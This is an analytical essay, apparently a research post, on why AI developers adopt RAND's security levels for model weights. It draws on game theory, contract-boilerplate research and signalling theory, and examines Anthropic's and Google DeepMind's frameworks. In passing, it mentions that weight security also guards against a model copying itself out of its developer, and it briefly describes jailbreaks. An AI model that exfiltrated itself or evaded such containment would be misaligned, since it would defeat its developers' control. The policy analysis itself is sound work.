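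In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that the new policy has no gate that a model must pass before release, and that Anthropic would not delay if it tried and failed to match its competitors. As version 3.4 is worded, the second complaint is correct when Anthropic is trying to match a single better safeguard, but not when all competitors have strong measures, because Anthropic promises to delay in that case.

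In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards but weakened its commitments on future security. The old policy was already conditional, since Anthropic began from strong safeguards but could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins from weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. In an assurance game this is a large change, because a cautious player's opening move affects what everyone else expects.

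Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. They argued that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if collective action is the real problem. They reacted rather negatively to the rewrite at first, but came to see it more favourably. They agreed that the collective action problem is real, and preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

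Anthropic's evidence that one company cannot reach SL4 alone is weaker than its general argument. Its announcement cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible", but the level it moved to the industry column was SL4. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, addressed state attackers more directly in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post giving his personal views. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to stop state-backed theft by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it to similar effect.

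Karnofsky thought slowing down might be right if the other developers were certain to do the same, but he did not find that plausible. In an assurance game, these are the preferences of a player who puts *p* close to zero. He also wrote that he doesn't regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which differs from the company's talk of collective action. If he is right, a common name for SL4 could help describe the security the industry lacks, but it would not bring the industry much closer to building it.

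### Security that rivals cannot see

Even in the more hopeful version of the spending game, each developer has to judge what its rivals have actually built. It can read that a rival aims for SL4, but it can't see the rival's networks, staff controls or failed attack tests. A company would struggle to prove its security, because the details that would convince a competitor would also help a thief, and because the company may not know about an intrusion. Each developer can therefore reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners.

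The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 why promises alone may not settle such doubts. In the original spending game, a developer that plans to stay insecure still wants its rival to secure, since it then gets 5 instead of 4. It would therefore announce "we will secure" whatever it intended to do, and a rival that understands this learns nothing from the announcement. But *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* cites experiments by Charness and others in which such messages did help people cooperate, and a study by Clark and colleagues as a counterexample. Players in assurance games also seem to do better when both sides can send messages. A shared scale might therefore help by letting developers exchange clear statements of intent, but Aumann's argument is a good reason not to expect those statements to lead to SL4 budgets.

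Checking a rival's security claims could change a developer's decision. Suppose a developer starts out 40% confident that its rival will secure. Every secure company announces SL4, and so do 90% of insecure ones, because announcing takes little effort. The announcement should therefore raise the developer's estimate only to 43% (0.40 divided by 0.40 + 0.54), still below the 57% at which securing becomes the better choice. Now suppose an auditor has to confirm the claim, and every secure company passes the audit but only 30% of insecure ones do. A confirmed claim raises the estimate to 69% (0.40 divided by 0.40 + 0.18), which is enough for the developer to secure.

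RAND's levels could make an audit of this kind easier, since an auditor needs to know which attackers the defences are supposed to stop. This is the best reason to think that common wording affects spending in the long run, even though it gives rivals little assurance until such audits happen. Developers would still have to agree on how to test for each level, and Google's refusal to be bound by the benchmarks leaves it unclear whether they will.

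Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved towards the regulation that Williams and Freund asked for. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists testing and auditing among them, along with evaluators inside the companies who have access similar to employees'. These evaluators could see much of what a company's rivals can't.

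In the same essay, Amodei revealed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay fits poorly with a strict reading of the spending game, because Anthropic accepted a disadvantage before any law required its rivals to do the same. However, delaying training differs from paying for SL4, and Anthropic may have expected to gain reputation or influence over legislation.

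If developers adopted RAND's levels mainly to coordinate, we would expect them to adopt common wording first, especially for goals that none of them has to meet yet. We would also expect them to spend more than they would for their own protection only after someone can verify rivals' security or penalise those who fall short. If a developer paid for SL4 without such verification or penalties, while its rivals visibly did not, that would be strong evidence against this account.

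## Citing a standard costs less than writing one

A developer might use RAND's levels even if no rival did, because citing a scale is less work than writing one. Lawyers call it incorporation by reference when one document adopts another's content by citing it. When Google DeepMind writes "security level 3" and refers readers to two pages of RAND's report, it doesn't have to describe crime syndicates and disgruntled employees itself.

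A cited standard can also cite other documents. The SL3 measures in RAND (2024) include part of a "maturity model" from the US cybersecurity agency and the controls in NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the US standards institute NIST. A company that adopted the SL3 benchmark in full would take on both, and their publishers can revise them.

### What a standard term saves

The closest research concerns contracts, where companies often reuse standard clauses. A company can adopt Delaware's entire corporate law, for example, by incorporating there. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) gives two economic reasons for preferring a standard clause to a custom one. A company gets learning benefits from the clause's past use, because earlier users have found the drafting errors, courts have ruled on what it means, and investors recognise it. It also gets network benefits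 from other companies' future use of the clause, and these overlap with the gains from coordination.

There is decent evidence for these benefits. Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, traced how clauses protecting bondholders against events such as debt-financed takeovers evolved in the late 1980s. They found moderate to strong support for learning or network effects, and for the costs of switching clauses. The banks that underwrote the bonds also significantly influenced which clauses companies chose.

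RAND's scale had little track record of this kind when Google adopted it in February 2025, nine months after publication, but the research behind it was finished. RAND had interviewed 32 experts, estimated how feasible 38 kinds of attack were for each class of attacker, and revised its lists of measures over several rounds of comments. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at frontier AI companies at the time, which probably made the result easier for those companies to use.

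A standard term can also protect the person who uses it. Kahan and Klausner suggested that a lawyer's reputation suffers less when a common clause fails than when a clause the lawyer wrote fails. The same may be true for a security chief whose company's model weights are stolen, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Clauses that nobody could explain

Copying can continue long after the reasons for it have gone. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (Gulati and Scott, 2012) studies the *pari passu* clause in government bonds, which promises that a country's debts will rank equally. After a Belgian court interpreted the clause in an unexpected way that threatened the market, more than 90% of new contracts still contained no attempt to clarify it.

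Most of the lawyers involved could not coherently explain the clause's origin or purpose, according to *It's the System, Stupid?* (2013), Richard Moorhead's review of the book for Jotwell. Columbia Law School's *Faculty Members Gather to Celebrate, Discuss New Book* (2012) reports a joke by Lee Buchheit, a leading lawyer in the field, that five practising lawyers would give "six different interpretations" of it. Gulati and Scott blamed the economics of large law firms, which depend on a high volume of deals and have little reason to pay for research into old wording. The book's title comes from a firm whose software could produce a contract in three and a half minutes.

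Even a costly ruling by an important court changed the wording slowly. In 2011, a New York court interpreted Argentina's version of the clause in a way that most of the market rejected. *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) found no meaningful revisions until late 2014, and trillions of dollars of bonds were issued with the old wording in the meantime. *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019) concluded from other types of deal that standard clauses finally change when an industry-wide event signals to lawyers that others will revise theirs too.

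Google has changed the wording of its RAND references three times since 2024 and specifies in footnotes which part of the report it means, so its use of RAND doesn't look like boilerplate. The phrase about tamper-resistant workstations in both Google's and Microsoft's frameworks looks more like boilerplate.

The contract research, however, gives a reason not to read much into small differences of wording. In *Variation in Boilerplate* (2017), Choi, Gulati and Scott examined 691 bond offerings by 90 governments. Only some versions of the clause contained the words "in right of payment", to which the New York court had attached weight. When the market finally revised the clause after the ruling, it abandoned the variants and returned to a single version. Variants that drafters had chosen deliberately should have survived, so their disappearance suggests that many of the differences had been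 accidents. Google's "generally aligned with" and Anthropic's "roughly in line with" may likewise differ only because different people wrote them.

### A simple model

Suppose that a developer has already decided how much security to build and needs words for it. Four costs matter:

- *D* is the cost of drafting its own scale and defending it to critics.
- *R* is the cost of citing RAND, such as studying the report and explaining how it applies.
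- *M* is the cost of poor fit, where RAND's scale doesn't suit the developer's systems or risks.
- *S* is the cost of the security itself.

The developer pays *D* + *S* if it writes its own scale and *R* + *M* + *S* if it cites RAND. *S* is in both totals, so the developer cites RAND when *D* > *R* + *M*. A saving in drafting can therefore explain why a company writes "SL3", but it gives no reason to expect the company to spend a different amount on security.

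The developer also chooses how much of RAND's report to cite. The numbers below are invented, and leave out *S*.

| Choice | Own drafting | Citing (*R*) | Poor fit (*M*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own scale | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| RAND's goals and benchmarks | 0 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| RAND's goals only | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| RAND's goals plus an addition of its own | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Most of the poor fit in this example comes from the benchmarks. A company that cites them has to compare its systems with a long list of controls and explain every departure. If it cites only the goals, it can keep its own security design, as Google does with an in-house framework that covers all its AI systems. The last row resembles Google's "Security Level 2+", which adds a few sentences to a level that didn't quite suit.

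The levels still fit imperfectly when a company cites only their goals. RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Google DeepMind also applies the levels to unauthorised modification of weights, and notes that the same security protects against a model copying itself out of the company. Altering a model requires different access from stealing terabytes of data, so a defence that meets SL3 against theft might not meet it against tampering.

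A serious weakness of the model is that a vague promise, such as "We will apply strong security", costs less than anything in the table, perhaps 1. Most of the twelve companies in METR's comparison chose something closer to that than to a numbered level. Easier drafting can explain why a company that wants to be specific borrows a scale, but not why it wants to be specific.

### When a citation could bind its author

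The cost of security no longer cancels out if citing RAND forces the developer to build something it would otherwise have skipped. Citing is then worthwhile only if *D* − *R* − *M* is greater than the extra cost, *E*. In the table, citing the goals alone saves 4 compared with writing a scale, so an *E* of 5 would be enough to deter the developer.

Meeting SL4 surely takes far more work than drafting a security scale, because some experts can draft a scale in a few months, while SL4 would change a company's buildings, hardware and daily work. No company would adopt SL4 just to avoid the drafting. So if developers cite RAND mainly to save effort, we would expect them to cite it loosely enough that the citation doesn't bind them. Google's frameworks fit that prediction, although a company might also want loose wording for other reasons, such as doubt about what will work.

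A citation could bind a developer if it pointed to a definite text and someone had the power to enforce it. A customer could write SL3 into a contract, for instance. Mitch and colleagues describe two other routes. The US government could authorise developers for federal use and revoke authorisation if they fell short, or an industry body could certify them and publicly withdraw the certificate. The benchmarks would probably then matter more than they do now, because an auditor or a court would need something concrete to compare with the developer's systems.

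The Argentine case shows that borrowed wording can cause harm later. The court held that a clause with no agreed meaning required Argentina to pay creditors who had refused its restructuring offer whenever it paid the others. In 2016 the judge explained that Argentina's misbehaviour had also been a reason for the order. Safety frameworks differ from bond contracts, but a developer that promised "RAND SL3" in a contract without further explanation would let someone else decide what the promise meant.

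### The best tool available

A simpler explanation is that developers cite RAND because nothing else meets their needs as well. Many technology companies already use older, more established security standards, but those standards set their requirements differently.

| Standard | What it provides | What sets the bar |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | A certificate that an organisation has a working system for managing security risks | The organisation's own assessment of its risks |
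| SOC 2 | An accounting firm's report on a company's controls | General criteria, which the company meets with controls it selects |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | A list of outcomes for organising a security programme | Targets that each organisation sets for itself |
| NIST SP 800-53 | A catalogue of security and privacy controls | How much harm a failure would cause: low, moderate or high |
| RAND's levels | Goals for protecting weights, with example measures | The attacker that the defences should stop |

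An ISO 27001 certificate doesn't show whether a developer could stop a criminal gang or only a lone hacker, so it is a poor way to express a rule such as "when a model can help build weapons, protect it from criminal gangs".

According to RAND, general frameworks such as NIST's have moved away from fixed levels so that each organisation can tailor its security. RAND thought this reasonable where a company bears most of the losses itself. Tailoring is less suitable where a theft would harm the public, because companies can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what adequate security means.

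NIST has since begun to adapt its catalogue for AI. In a draft outline for systems that make predictions, NIST (2026) assumes that a failure would have a moderate impact and starts from the matching set of controls. NIST doesn't require anyone to use these adaptations. A developer could combine them with RAND's levels, but the adaptations don't specify an attacker, so they can't replace the levels.

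ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, graded security by attacker before RAND did. Its four levels rise with the attacker's skill, resources and motivation. RAND cites it as an example of a framework that can be concrete because its scope is narrower. But the series was designed for places like factories and power plants, so a developer that wanted to grade the security of model weights by attacker realistically had to use RAND's levels or write its own.

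Google called RAND's framework "the most useful reference in this area", which lends this explanation some support. But Google was referring only to the AI research thresholds, and the praise is modest because there were few other references.

The timing also favours the best-tool explanation over the idea that developers cited RAND to save drafting work. Google and Anthropic had already done most of the work, *D*, of drafting their own scales before they named RAND's levels. The best-tool explanation also fits the fact that Google often alters RAND's scale where it doesn't suit.

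Wide use doesn't prove quality, however. Kahan and Klausner granted that most standard terms seem to work reasonably well, but they found some that apparently didn't, and argued that a poor term could in theory become standard from the start. Neither the best-tool explanation nor the cost model implies that companies became more secure, since a company can choose an excellent scale for measuring its security without improving it.

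### Who fills in the rest

RAND's 2024 report leaves two large gaps for developers who cite it. It doesn't cover the research know-how behind a model, and it only outlines how to reach the highest security levels. Others have since started to fill both gaps.

Know-how matters most for the AI research thresholds, where Google recommends its highest security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief can use a stolen training method to build several generations of models, rather than just run the one model whose weights were stolen. Some of the most valuable ideas are also small enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

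The 2026 report draws on 20 experts and lists 44 ways to steal such insights. A company that wants to protect them first needs a suitable level of weight security, then adds further measures. It can choose different levels for weights and insights, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, so readers can't infer from "RAND SL4" in a framework how well the company protects its research secrets. The measures for the top two levels of insight security include compartmented facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which would disrupt daily work more than locking down a set of weights.

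The other gap is between SL5's goal and the controls that would achieve it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which a non-profit task force published in draft in March 2026, takes its goal from RAND and most of its structure from NIST SP 800-53. The draft lists only what SL5 adds to or changes in NIST's existing controls (the "diff"), so it too incorporates another standard by reference. Its requirements for buildings rely on the US government's rules for facilities that handle its most sensitive intelligence.

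The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. This first draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Weights would sit in isolated enclaves, each within a single facility, and any transfer above a set bandwidth limit would require encrypted physical media. The task force acknowledges that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. It also doesn't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government's help.

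None of these costs are apparent from RAND's one-sentence goal for SL5. The draft shows developers how large the model's *M* and *E* could be. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but the task force thanks them as individuals and notes that listing them doesn't imply endorsement.

### Does detail put developers off?

If poor fit is the main drawback of citing a standard, developers should become less willing to cite RAND's work as it becomes more specific. The clearest evidence for this is that Google accepts RAND's goals but declines its benchmarks. Google and Anthropic also recommend nothing above SL4, while engineers are now writing detailed controls for SL5, but this is weak evidence because both companies stopped at SL4 before the recent SL5 draft came out.

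Magic is a counterexample because it cites RAND for measures without naming a level, although it can choose which measures to use. Amazon's framework also names a precise encryption standard. Encryption is a settled technology that works much the same way at every company, so a detailed standard for it suits almost all of them. Detail probably deters developers mainly where experts still disagree or companies' systems differ, and both are true of SL4.

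A detailed standard for SL4 would be a much better test than the SL5 draft, because Google and Anthropic already use SL4 in their recommendations. If they adopted the standard's controls, poor fit would seem a smaller obstacle than Google's footnote suggests. If they kept the term "SL4" but disclaimed the new standard, that would be strong evidence that the lack of detail was part of the appeal.

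## Borrowing RAND's authority

Readers may suspect a developer that writes its own security scale of setting levels it can easily reach, however well the scale is drafted. RAND raised a milder version of this worry, warning that one security team's "idiosyncratic view" could have consequences far beyond its own company. A developer that cites RAND can answer that its definitions came from an organization that doesn't sell AI models.

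### Which kind of legitimacy, and for whom

The developer gains what sociologists would call legitimacy. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) defined it roughly as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable or proper by the standards of the society around it. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its judgement that the organisation is doing the right thing, and cognitive legitimacy on the organisation making sense to people, ideally to the point that they take it for granted.

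RAND's levels don't offer much to customers, the obvious source of pragmatic legitimacy. A business that uses a commercial model mostly wants its own data kept safe, while the levels are about securing the developer's weights. A SOC 2 report is closer to what the business needs. A company that wants to sell to US agencies has to go through federal accreditation schemes, and citing RAND doesn't exempt it. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a House committee on behalf of Anthropic, which he co-founded, that two of these schemes should approve whole families of models instead of requiring a new authorisation for every version.

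RAND's name may still help with defence officials. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. If those companies now want defence partnerships, RAND's scale is convenient to cite because the Pentagon has worked with RAND for decades.

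Moral legitimacy matters more with critics, and with employees who worry about what they are building. A developer looks more responsible when it accepts someone else's standard than when it sets its own. There is a little evidence that this works, though it is a single remark from one commentator. Mowshowitz, who criticised much of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, wrote "Good" after noting that its industry recommendations covered insiders up to the chief executive and named RAND SL4. Anthropic received this approval even though it had not promised to reach that level.

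Cognitive legitimacy is probably the easiest kind for RAND to supply. An official can look up "SL3" in a document that no developer owns, but has to learn Anthropic's system to understand "ASL-3". Nobody takes RAND's levels for granted yet, though, since most frameworks don't use them.

### Where RAND's standing comes from

RAND began just after the Second World War as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Its Cold War work on nuclear strategy made it famous. That history lends credibility to a security scale whose top levels concern foreign intelligence agencies, a subject on which a software company has little authority.

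In *Think Tanks in America* (2012), the sociologist Thomas Medvetz places think tanks between universities, politics, business and the media. They have to look scholarly enough to be believed while staying useful to politicians, donors and journalists, and they draw some of their credibility from each of the four. RAND's report on model weights fits his description well. Two peer reviewers read it, one from RAND and one from the Center for a New American Security, another think tank. Gifts from RAND's supporters funded it. Its 32 interviewees included developers' staff and six government specialists in information security, and its acknowledgements name Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser.

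A developer that cites the report benefits from its credibility without having to find its own reviewers or former officials. That credibility may not fully extend to the developer, because RAND's reviewers assessed the scale and not any company's systems. The experts whom RAND thanks also did not all agree with its conclusions.

RAND also did not decide which models need which level. It describes an "ongoing, lively debate" about how much security different models need, if any, and offers to help defend whichever ones people decide to protect. Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for a model that could help with weapons. RAND's authority supports the definition of level 2, but the judgement that this level is enough for such a model is entirely Google's. Because the definition and the judgement appear in the same line of a table, a hurried reader could easily credit RAND with both.

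### What a citation reveals

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) when an action can reveal something observers can't see. In his model, employers can't see how productive an applicant will be. They can learn this from a degree if earning one is harder for less productive people, because then only the productive ones find it worthwhile. If a degree were equally hard for everyone, either everyone would get one or nobody would, and employers would learn nothing from it.

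Citing RAND fails this test because reading its report and writing "SL3" takes an insecure developer no more effort than a secure one. If a reputation for good security is worth more than that effort, both gain by citing a level. The citation would carry information only if it were worth the effort for a secure developer but not for an insecure one. A citation does show that somebody at the company has read the report and thinks about security in terms of attackers, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether attackers would get in.

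On this view, RAND's name could improve a developer's reputation only with people who don't think hard about it, and some audiences surely don't. But the argument doesn't account for what can happen after a developer cites RAND.

### Turning the yardstick on the developer

When a developer states its security goal in RAND's terms, outsiders can judge it by a standard it has accepted. If they write that the company "is below SL3", it can't easily reply that the scale is unfair or that its critics have misunderstood it. This criticism would hurt an insecure developer but not a secure one, so citing RAND could pass Spence's test after all.

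Let *q* be the chance that someone credible exposes a shortfall, *L* the developer's loss if that happens, and *E* the cost of building the missing security. With the numbers above, an insecure developer has three options:

- If it doesn't cite the level, it gets 0.
- If it cites the level and stays insecure, it gets 8 − *qL* on average.
- If it cites the level and builds the security, it gets 8 − *E*.

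The developer builds the security only if *E* is smaller than both *qL* and 8. If exposure would cost it 40 and has a 5% chance of happening, the expected loss is 2, so the developer will cite the level and skip any security that costs more than 2. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 20, which is more than the developer gains from an empty claim. It still won't spend more than 8 on security, because it would do better by not claiming the level.

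So however good the graders are, a developer won't spend more to make its claim true than the reputation for security is worth. The limit is somewhat higher if the developer has already made the claim, because backing down is embarrassing too. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, complained in *responsible scaling policy v3* that many people treated any loosening of the policy as inherently dishonourable. If the reputation is worth 10 and backing down would cost another 5, the developer will spend up to 15 to keep its claim true. SL4 would probably cost far more than any developer's reputation for security is worth, in which case better grading would lead developers to promise less. Anthropic recommended SL4 to the industry without promising it, which fits this, though the reason it gave was collective action.

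Karnofsky gives the best evidence that embarrassment can lead companies to spend money. He helped design policies of this kind in 2023, partly because companies work to avoid falling short of standards they have publicly set for themselves. He believes the approach worked at Anthropic for jailbreaks, which are tricks users try to get around a model's safeguards. Resisting jailbreaks required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he thinks Anthropic would not have achieved its level of resistance without something very much like its policy.

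The standard in that case was Anthropic's own, so a company can be embarrassed into acting without an outside authority. But an outside definition might leave less room for interpretation. According to Karnofsky, some people at Anthropic thought ASL-3 meant that even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access couldn't steal the weights. Others thought it didn't require protection against such insiders. He considered the first goal unrealistic in the time available and thought Anthropic probably met the second even without one of its main new controls. RAND's SL3 explicitly covers insiders, so a promise to meet it would have made the less demanding interpretation much harder to defend, which could also be a reason not to make the promise.

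RAND's levels can change what developers spend on security only if outsiders can apply them credibly. RAND warned that judging which real systems meet its levels is "a challenging and even controversial task", and its report includes no procedure for certifying anyone. The Future of Life Institute already grades developers on safety. In its July 2026 index, it moved Meta up from sixth to fourth place and xAI down from fourth to seventh, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But an overall safety ranking combines many subjects, so a developer with weak security could make up for it in other areas.

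Graders also need access, which the developer controls. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic on RAND's scale. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection is reasonable, but a company that can always raise it is fairly well protected from outside grading. Anthropic has given outsiders some access. It now publishes regular Risk Reports, which are meant to cover any gap between its own safeguards and its recommendations for the industry, including SL4. In some circumstances outside experts must review a report with few or no redactions. However, they are guaranteed access only to the report, and reading a description of a network reveals much less than trying to break into it.

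Finally, someone has to penalize the developer for a bad grade. Karnofsky expects the pressure on companies to depend on how worried people are about AI in general. Inside a company, he lists more immediate penalties: embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews. He thinks these give staff a strong incentive even without a threat to stop training models. Harsh penalties can backfire, though. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he didn't think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements.

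Outsiders can also apply RAND's scale to companies that never adopted it, which is a further difficulty for the idea that adopting the scale is what exposes a developer to being judged by it. The December ratings covered OpenAI, whose framework, as METR quoted it, names no RAND level. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay that described future security in terms of Anthropic's ASLs, translated its ASL-4 standard into roughly SL4 and called that insufficient. Critics who think developers are failing also tend to respect RAND. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former part-time member of Anthropic's security team made a point of thanking people working on the problem at RAND.

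A developer therefore risks some embarrassment if it rates poorly on RAND's scale, whether or not it cites RAND. In the model, *L* should include only the extra loss from having accepted the scale, and that loss may be small. OpenAI can reply that it never promised a RAND level, but the public may not care much about that distinction.

### Where developers mention RAND

If developers cite RAND for its authority, they are likely to name it in prominent places, such as announcements and testimony. If they mainly want to save drafting work, they may name it only in technical definitions and footnotes. In the documents below, Google DeepMind names RAND only in its frameworks, while Anthropic also names it in an announcement.

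| Document | Likely readers | Use of RAND's name |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework 2.0, February 2025 | Specialists | In the recommended levels themselves |
| Google DeepMind's announcement of 2.0 | General public | None; the levels draw on "wider research" |
| Google DeepMind's frameworks 3.0 and 3.1 | Specialists | Moved to the notes that explain the levels |
| Anthropic's testimony to Congress, June 2025 | Politicians | None |
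| Anthropic's announcement of policy 3.0, February 2026 | General public | In the main text, on why SL5 is out of reach |
| Anthropic's policy 3.4, July 2026 | Specialists | In the recommendations to the industry |

Google's record counts against the idea that developers adopted RAND's levels to borrow its authority. Google DeepMind did not name RAND when it announced its new security levels. The announcement mentioned the Seoul commitments and the company's work with experts in "industry, academia, and government", so Google was willing to associate itself with outsiders. It later made RAND's name less prominent in the framework as well.

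Anthropic's testimony is weaker evidence because Clark had no particular reason to bring up the levels. Although a committee concerned with the Chinese Communist Party ought to be an ideal audience for RAND's name, he spoke to it about chips, testing and government use of AI. He said nothing about protecting weights, apart from proposing export restrictions on some of them.

The best example of borrowed authority is the February 2026 announcement, in which Anthropic used RAND's judgement to justify a limit on its promises. A company that says on its own authority that the highest level of security is impossible sounds as if it is making excuses. Anthropic instead quoted RAND on SL5, including its judgement that reaching that level will probably take help from the national security community. Karnofsky quoted the same passage in his own post. Spence's objection has less force here, because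 RAND's judgement is evidence of how hard SL5 is, whoever quotes it. But that judgement was nearly two years old by then and didn't cover SL4.

Where a developer cites RAND is an imperfect test of whether it wants RAND's authority, because the readers whose approval matters most may be the regulators and security specialists who read footnotes. Most readers of a press release have never heard of model weights. A better test would be whether developers switched if a little-known group published a scale that suited their systems better than RAND's. Those that cite RAND to save work would probably switch, while those that want its name would probably keep citing it.

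## Imitation among developers and a shared security profession

A developer might also use RAND's levels because its rivals do, or because the people who run its security were trained to think in similar terms. Sociologists call this tendency of organisations in one field to grow alike "institutional isomorphism". In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argued that once organisations form a recognisable field, rational managers make them more similar even while trying to change them.

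They described three ways that organisations become alike. In the coercive route, organisations respond to pressure from the law and from other organisations they depend on. In the mimetic route, organisations that are unsure what works copy one another. In the normative route, members of a profession learn the same methods and take them to whichever organisation employs them. The mimetic and normative routes need no regulator. They could affect security differently, because a developer can copy a rival's wording for almost nothing, while a newly hired security chief will probably ask for a budget.

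### Copying when nobody knows what works

DiMaggio and Powell linked similarity among organizations to unclear goals and uncertain technology. Model weight security involves a lot of both, especially at the higher levels, where RAND's experts disagreed about what would stop a leading intelligence agency. A security chief who can't resolve that disagreement may sensibly look at what other companies have decided.

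*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how a whole group can go wrong through sensible copying. In an informational cascade, people do best to follow those who chose before them, even if their own information suggests otherwise. Suppose several security chiefs decide in turn whether to adopt a new scale, which is equally likely to be useful or useless. Each studies it privately and reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. Each can see what the earlier chiefs decided, but not their reasons.

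- The first chief has only a private verdict to go on. It is favourable, so the first company adopts the scale.
- The second chief can work out what the first one concluded. If the second verdict is favourable too, the company adopts. If it is unfavourable, the two verdicts cancel out and the chief tosses a coin.
- The third chief sees two adoptions. Even after an unfavourable verdict of their own, the chance that the scale is useful is still about 57%, so the third company adopts as well.

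The third chief would have adopted either way, so the fourth learns nothing from that decision and faces the same choice. Every later company adopts because of two early decisions, one of which may have been a coin toss. With these numbers, the industry settles on the right choice about 75% of the time, which is hardly better than one chief deciding alone. If twelve chiefs had pooled their judgments and followed the majority, they would have been right about 92% of the time.

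People do seem to imitate each other like this in practice. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of research and cites patients who refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. It also cites an experiment in which financial professionals in Chicago followed other people's mistakes instead of their own information.

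RAND's levels have not spread in this way. With chiefs who are right 70% of the time, the model gives a 96% chance that a cascade has begun after four decisions, yet only three of the twelve companies in METR's comparison cite RAND. A cascade can also lead companies to reject a standard, and the other companies might have taken their rivals' silence about RAND as a bad sign. But Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks before the finished scale existed, so leaving it out did not mean they had rejected it.

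Another assumption of the model is that reasons stay hidden, but anyone can read RAND's report, and Google has published its reasons for using the levels. According to the 2021 review, people eventually settle on the right choice when they can see one another's information as well as their actions, and they copy more when gathering their own information takes more resources. Smaller developers should therefore have been the most eager to borrow RAND's levels, but Cohere and Naver wrote less about security than Google did.

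Security chiefs could also copy one another to protect their reputations. The 1992 article cites a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which managers imitate a predecessor to look capable. A chief whose company loses its weights could more easily explain the loss if every other company had used the same standard. But this motive would lead chiefs to do what most companies already do, and most companies don't name a level.

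Cascades are also fragile. A cascade rests on very little information however many people have joined it, so a small piece of public news can reverse it. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrasted this with conformity that comes from punishing deviants, from the benefits of matching others or from a preference for conforming, which becomes sturdier the longer it lasts. If developers had merely copied one another's use of RAND's levels, a theft from a company that claimed SL3 might lead them all to drop the scale at once. Developers that benefit from sharing terms would be more likely to keep the scale and argue about whether the company had really reached SL3.

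### Early adopters and late ones

Studies of how management reforms spread give a more precise prediction about who copies and when. Tolbert and Zucker (1983) studied how city governments adopted civil service procedures between 1880 and 1935. Cities that adopted them before 1915 appeared to be solving particular problems in their own administrations. Later cities adopted them because people had come to expect them of a proper city government.

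In *Customization or conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) used surveys and archival records to look for the same pattern in more than 2,700 American hospitals adopting total quality management, a programme for reducing errors and improving performance. The researchers expected later adopters to follow the programme's usual form more closely. They also expected close conformity to bring a hospital more legitimacy but less efficiency.

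*Customization Or Conformity?* reports that, as Westphal and colleagues expected, early adopters tailored the programme to become more efficient, while later ones gained legitimacy by adopting the standard form. The researchers also predicted that having more partners with a programme would lead late-adopting hospitals to conform more and early adopters to conform less. Early hospitals presumably learned from their partners how to adapt the programme, while late ones learned what a respectable programme looked like. If the same holds for AI companies, close contact between security teams could lead to tailored security among early adopters and matching documents among late ones.

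*The Sequence of Isomorphism* (Seyfried, Döring and Ansmann, 2022) found a similar difference in motives in two surveys of German hospitals and universities. Early adopters of quality management were more likely to have practical reasons, while late adopters were more likely to be responding to what others expected of them. Managers may give flattering reasons for their decisions, but early and late adopters have the same temptation to do so, which means it probably doesn't explain the difference.

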